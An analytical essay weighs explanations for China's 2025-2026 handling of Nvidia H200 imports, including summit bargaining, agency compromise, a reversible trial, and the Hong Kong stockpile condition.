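When Chinese customs blocked the H200 in January, some analysts thought Beijing was preparing for talks. Trump was expected there in April, and the restrictions could serve as a bargaining chip, according to Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say*. A contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations collection that includes McGuire's piece warned that China "could come back demanding the Blackwell or something else".

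Beijing gains from refusing the H200 only if Washington cares whether the chip sells. The Trump administration did care somewhat. It had spent political capital on the policy, and sales of two million chips at $27,000 each could have brought in up to $13.5 billion in duty. But many in Congress were happy for the chips not to go to China, and every month of delay also hurt China's own companies.

The dates allow a rough test.

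| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in South Korea |
| November 2025 | Beijing reportedly bars foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres |
| December 8, 2025 | Trump says he will allow H200 sales |
| January 13, 2026 | Chinese customs agents hear that the H200 may not enter |
| Late January 2026 | Beijing reportedly approves more than 400,000 H200s, on unfinished conditions |
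| May 15, 2026 | Trump leaves Beijing after meeting Xi |
| July 8, 2026 | The Information reports the plan to admit limited numbers |
| August 18, 2026 | The Financial Times reports the first deliveries |

Summits seem to have influenced American policy. Trump's offer came about six weeks after the meeting in South Korea, and AsiaOne linked the two. Beijing's decisions match the summit dates less closely. It tightened its rules on foreign chips in the weeks after the first meeting, although returning a favour would have meant loosening them. In January it reversed the customs block, at least on paper, within about two weeks. That was months before Trump's visit, so if the block was leverage, Beijing gave it up early for no visible return.

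The May meeting is the better test, and it produced no immediate change. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip export controls were not a major topic there, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. He may have been playing the subject down, because Democrats were accusing Trump of trading away national security. But no H200 had reached a Chinese buyer by mid-May, and the July plan came nearly eight weeks after Trump left. Either a private understanding or an ordinary decision about computing shortages, which is what The Information's sources described, could take that long to carry out.

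A looser version of the argument doesn't depend on summits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argued that Beijing keeps "significant strategic leverage" by approving imports selectively or tying them to purchases of Chinese chips. Such terms also help Chinese chipmakers, so Beijing could gain leverage even if that wasn't its aim. This version is plausible but hard to test, because almost any limit on imports would fit it.

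### A compromise, or a trial that Beijing could reverse

Wu Xinbo told Ng that views within China were divided on whether to keep buying American chips, which still performed better, or concentrate on domestic ones. He thought tighter American controls would strengthen those who favoured domestic chips. Wu advises the foreign ministry and is the named source closest to an insider, though that ministry is not among those reported to decide on imports. The South China Morning Post's analysts also described the July plan as a "middle-ground solution".

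The terms look like a compromise. Sending inference work to Chinese chips could satisfy an industry official, keeping sensitive data off the H200 could satisfy a security official, and letting the leading companies have some H200s could satisfy someone responsible for AI development. The Cyberspace Administration may have sought the data limits and the industry ministry the preference for Chinese processors, but no source has described such negotiations. A single NDRC official weighing the same concerns might have written identical terms.

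Contradictory instructions are better evidence of disagreement between agencies. Two ministries reportedly approved H200 purchases in January, only about two weeks after customs blocked the chip. Sources told The Standard that disputes over sale terms had held up shipments in both countries. The January episode could also have been one policy that changed quickly, or that reporters saw only in part, but disagreement between agencies is a simple explanation.

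The main evidence that the terms are a trial is that the lots were small and equal. If several companies received about 10,000 chips each, officials were probably not weighing each company's needs closely, since ByteDance had wanted 20 times as many. Such lots make sense as a first step that would let Beijing see whether orders for Chinese chips fell. Officials could stop by approving nothing more, with no published rule to repeal. One of the Financial Times' sources hoped the control would "loosen up gradually", so at least one person close to the trade did not think the terms were final.

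A trial should lead to a further decision, though. The lots that Reuters described in November were no bigger than those in the August report, and neither account mentioned a second lot for anyone, a review date or a requirement to report results. The limit may have been under review, or it may have become the policy. The trial theory is also hard to test, because its supporters could cite either more approvals or a complete stop as the result of the trial.

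### Did Beijing mean the chips in Hong Kong to sit unused?

The argument that it did runs as follows:

1. Beijing wanted most of each company's allowance kept outside the mainland.
2. It pointed companies to Hong Kong.
3. Hong Kong could not run that many chips.
4. Officials knew this.
5. Therefore they wanted the chips unused.

The third step is only partly right. Hong Kong could probably have run one or two lots in 2026, though not all the chips that ByteDance and Tencent had left over, so the condition was not impossible for a company that wanted to start small.

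The fourth step is likely but unproven. The NDRC plans energy and data centres on the mainland, so its staff could have worked out the power demand quickly. But Hong Kong manages its own electricity supply, and no source says that anyone in Beijing looked at the figures.

The last step does not follow from the others. People often make rules they know will be inconvenient without intending the inconvenience. Beijing could also have kept the chips unused more easily by continuing to tell companies not to buy them, as it had for months. Permission to use Hong Kong made it easier for a company to run H200s, even if only a few thousand of them.

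An outright refusal, however, would have annoyed powerful companies, and possibly Trump. By offering an option that hardly worked, officials could approve imports and still get most of the effect of a refusal. This is possible, and the protection theory would then apply in full, since idle H200s don't displace Huawei chips. But it requires officials to have thought fairly carefully about Hong Kong's data centres, and there is no direct evidence that they did.

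Three other explanations need less planning.

Officials may have cared only that the chips stayed out of the mainland, and been **indifferent** to whether companies could find space for them in Hong Kong. This fits the complaint to the Financial Times that companies were struggling to use the chips there, and the lack of any report that Beijing was helping or hindering them.

**Poor coordination between the two governments** could explain the Hong Kong condition. The newsletter AI Central reports that US conditions required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to reserve Nvidia purchases for their overseas operations. Its account of the US conditions fits the January rule. Hong Kong satisfies both governments because Washington counts it as China and Chinese customs treats it as outside the mainland. An official looking for a place both would accept would have chosen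 Hong Kong without considering its electricity supply.

Another possible explanation is that Beijing wanted the option of admitting the chips later. Hong Kong is a short drive from Shenzhen, and the NDRC could admit chips held there within days if Chinese chips disappointed or Washington cut off other supplies. Reuters' sources described the stockpile as awaiting shipment to the mainland, which suggests that at least its owners saw it as supply for later. But Beijing may not have planned the stockpile, since Nvidia probably owned most of the chips and would have had its own reasons for keeping them close to its customers. The option also loses value quickly, because the H200 was already a generation behind in 2026.

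Hong Kong's plans are weak evidence against the idea that Beijing is deliberately relying on the city's lack of capacity. In March 2026 the Hong Kong government chose a mainland company to develop the large Sandy Ridge site, a project Beijing would have had reason to discourage if it wanted the shortage to continue. But the site will open too late to matter much for the H200, so Beijing could have tolerated it anyway.

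The legal explanation is the strongest of these because it accounts for the choice of Hong Kong over Singapore or Malaysia. It is also compatible with official indifference, as officials could have picked the city because both sets of rules allowed it, without minding that few chips would run there.

### Which explanations can hold together?

Protection and competitiveness only partly conflict, because Chinese chips compete best in inference, while developers most want the H200 for training. Beijing can therefore admit some H200s for training without taking many sales from Huawei, as long as the number is small enough that companies have few to spare for inference. Together, the two aims would explain both the training term and the small lots, which neither aim explains well alone.

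Moderate distrust of Nvidia is compatible with these explanations, because officials can limit the risk by restricting who uses the chips and with what data. The approvals don't fit a belief that the chips were dangerous, since Beijing would have been letting its most important AI companies use compromised hardware. Bargaining leverage could have been a side benefit, but it does not seem to have determined the timing.

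If Beijing wanted the Hong Kong chips to go unused, that would fit the aim of protecting Huawei but not the aim of helping Chinese developers, who could have trained models on them without taking much work from Huawei. It would mean Beijing put Huawei's future sales well ahead of developers' needs. The batches it let into the mainland suggest it weighed the two more evenly.
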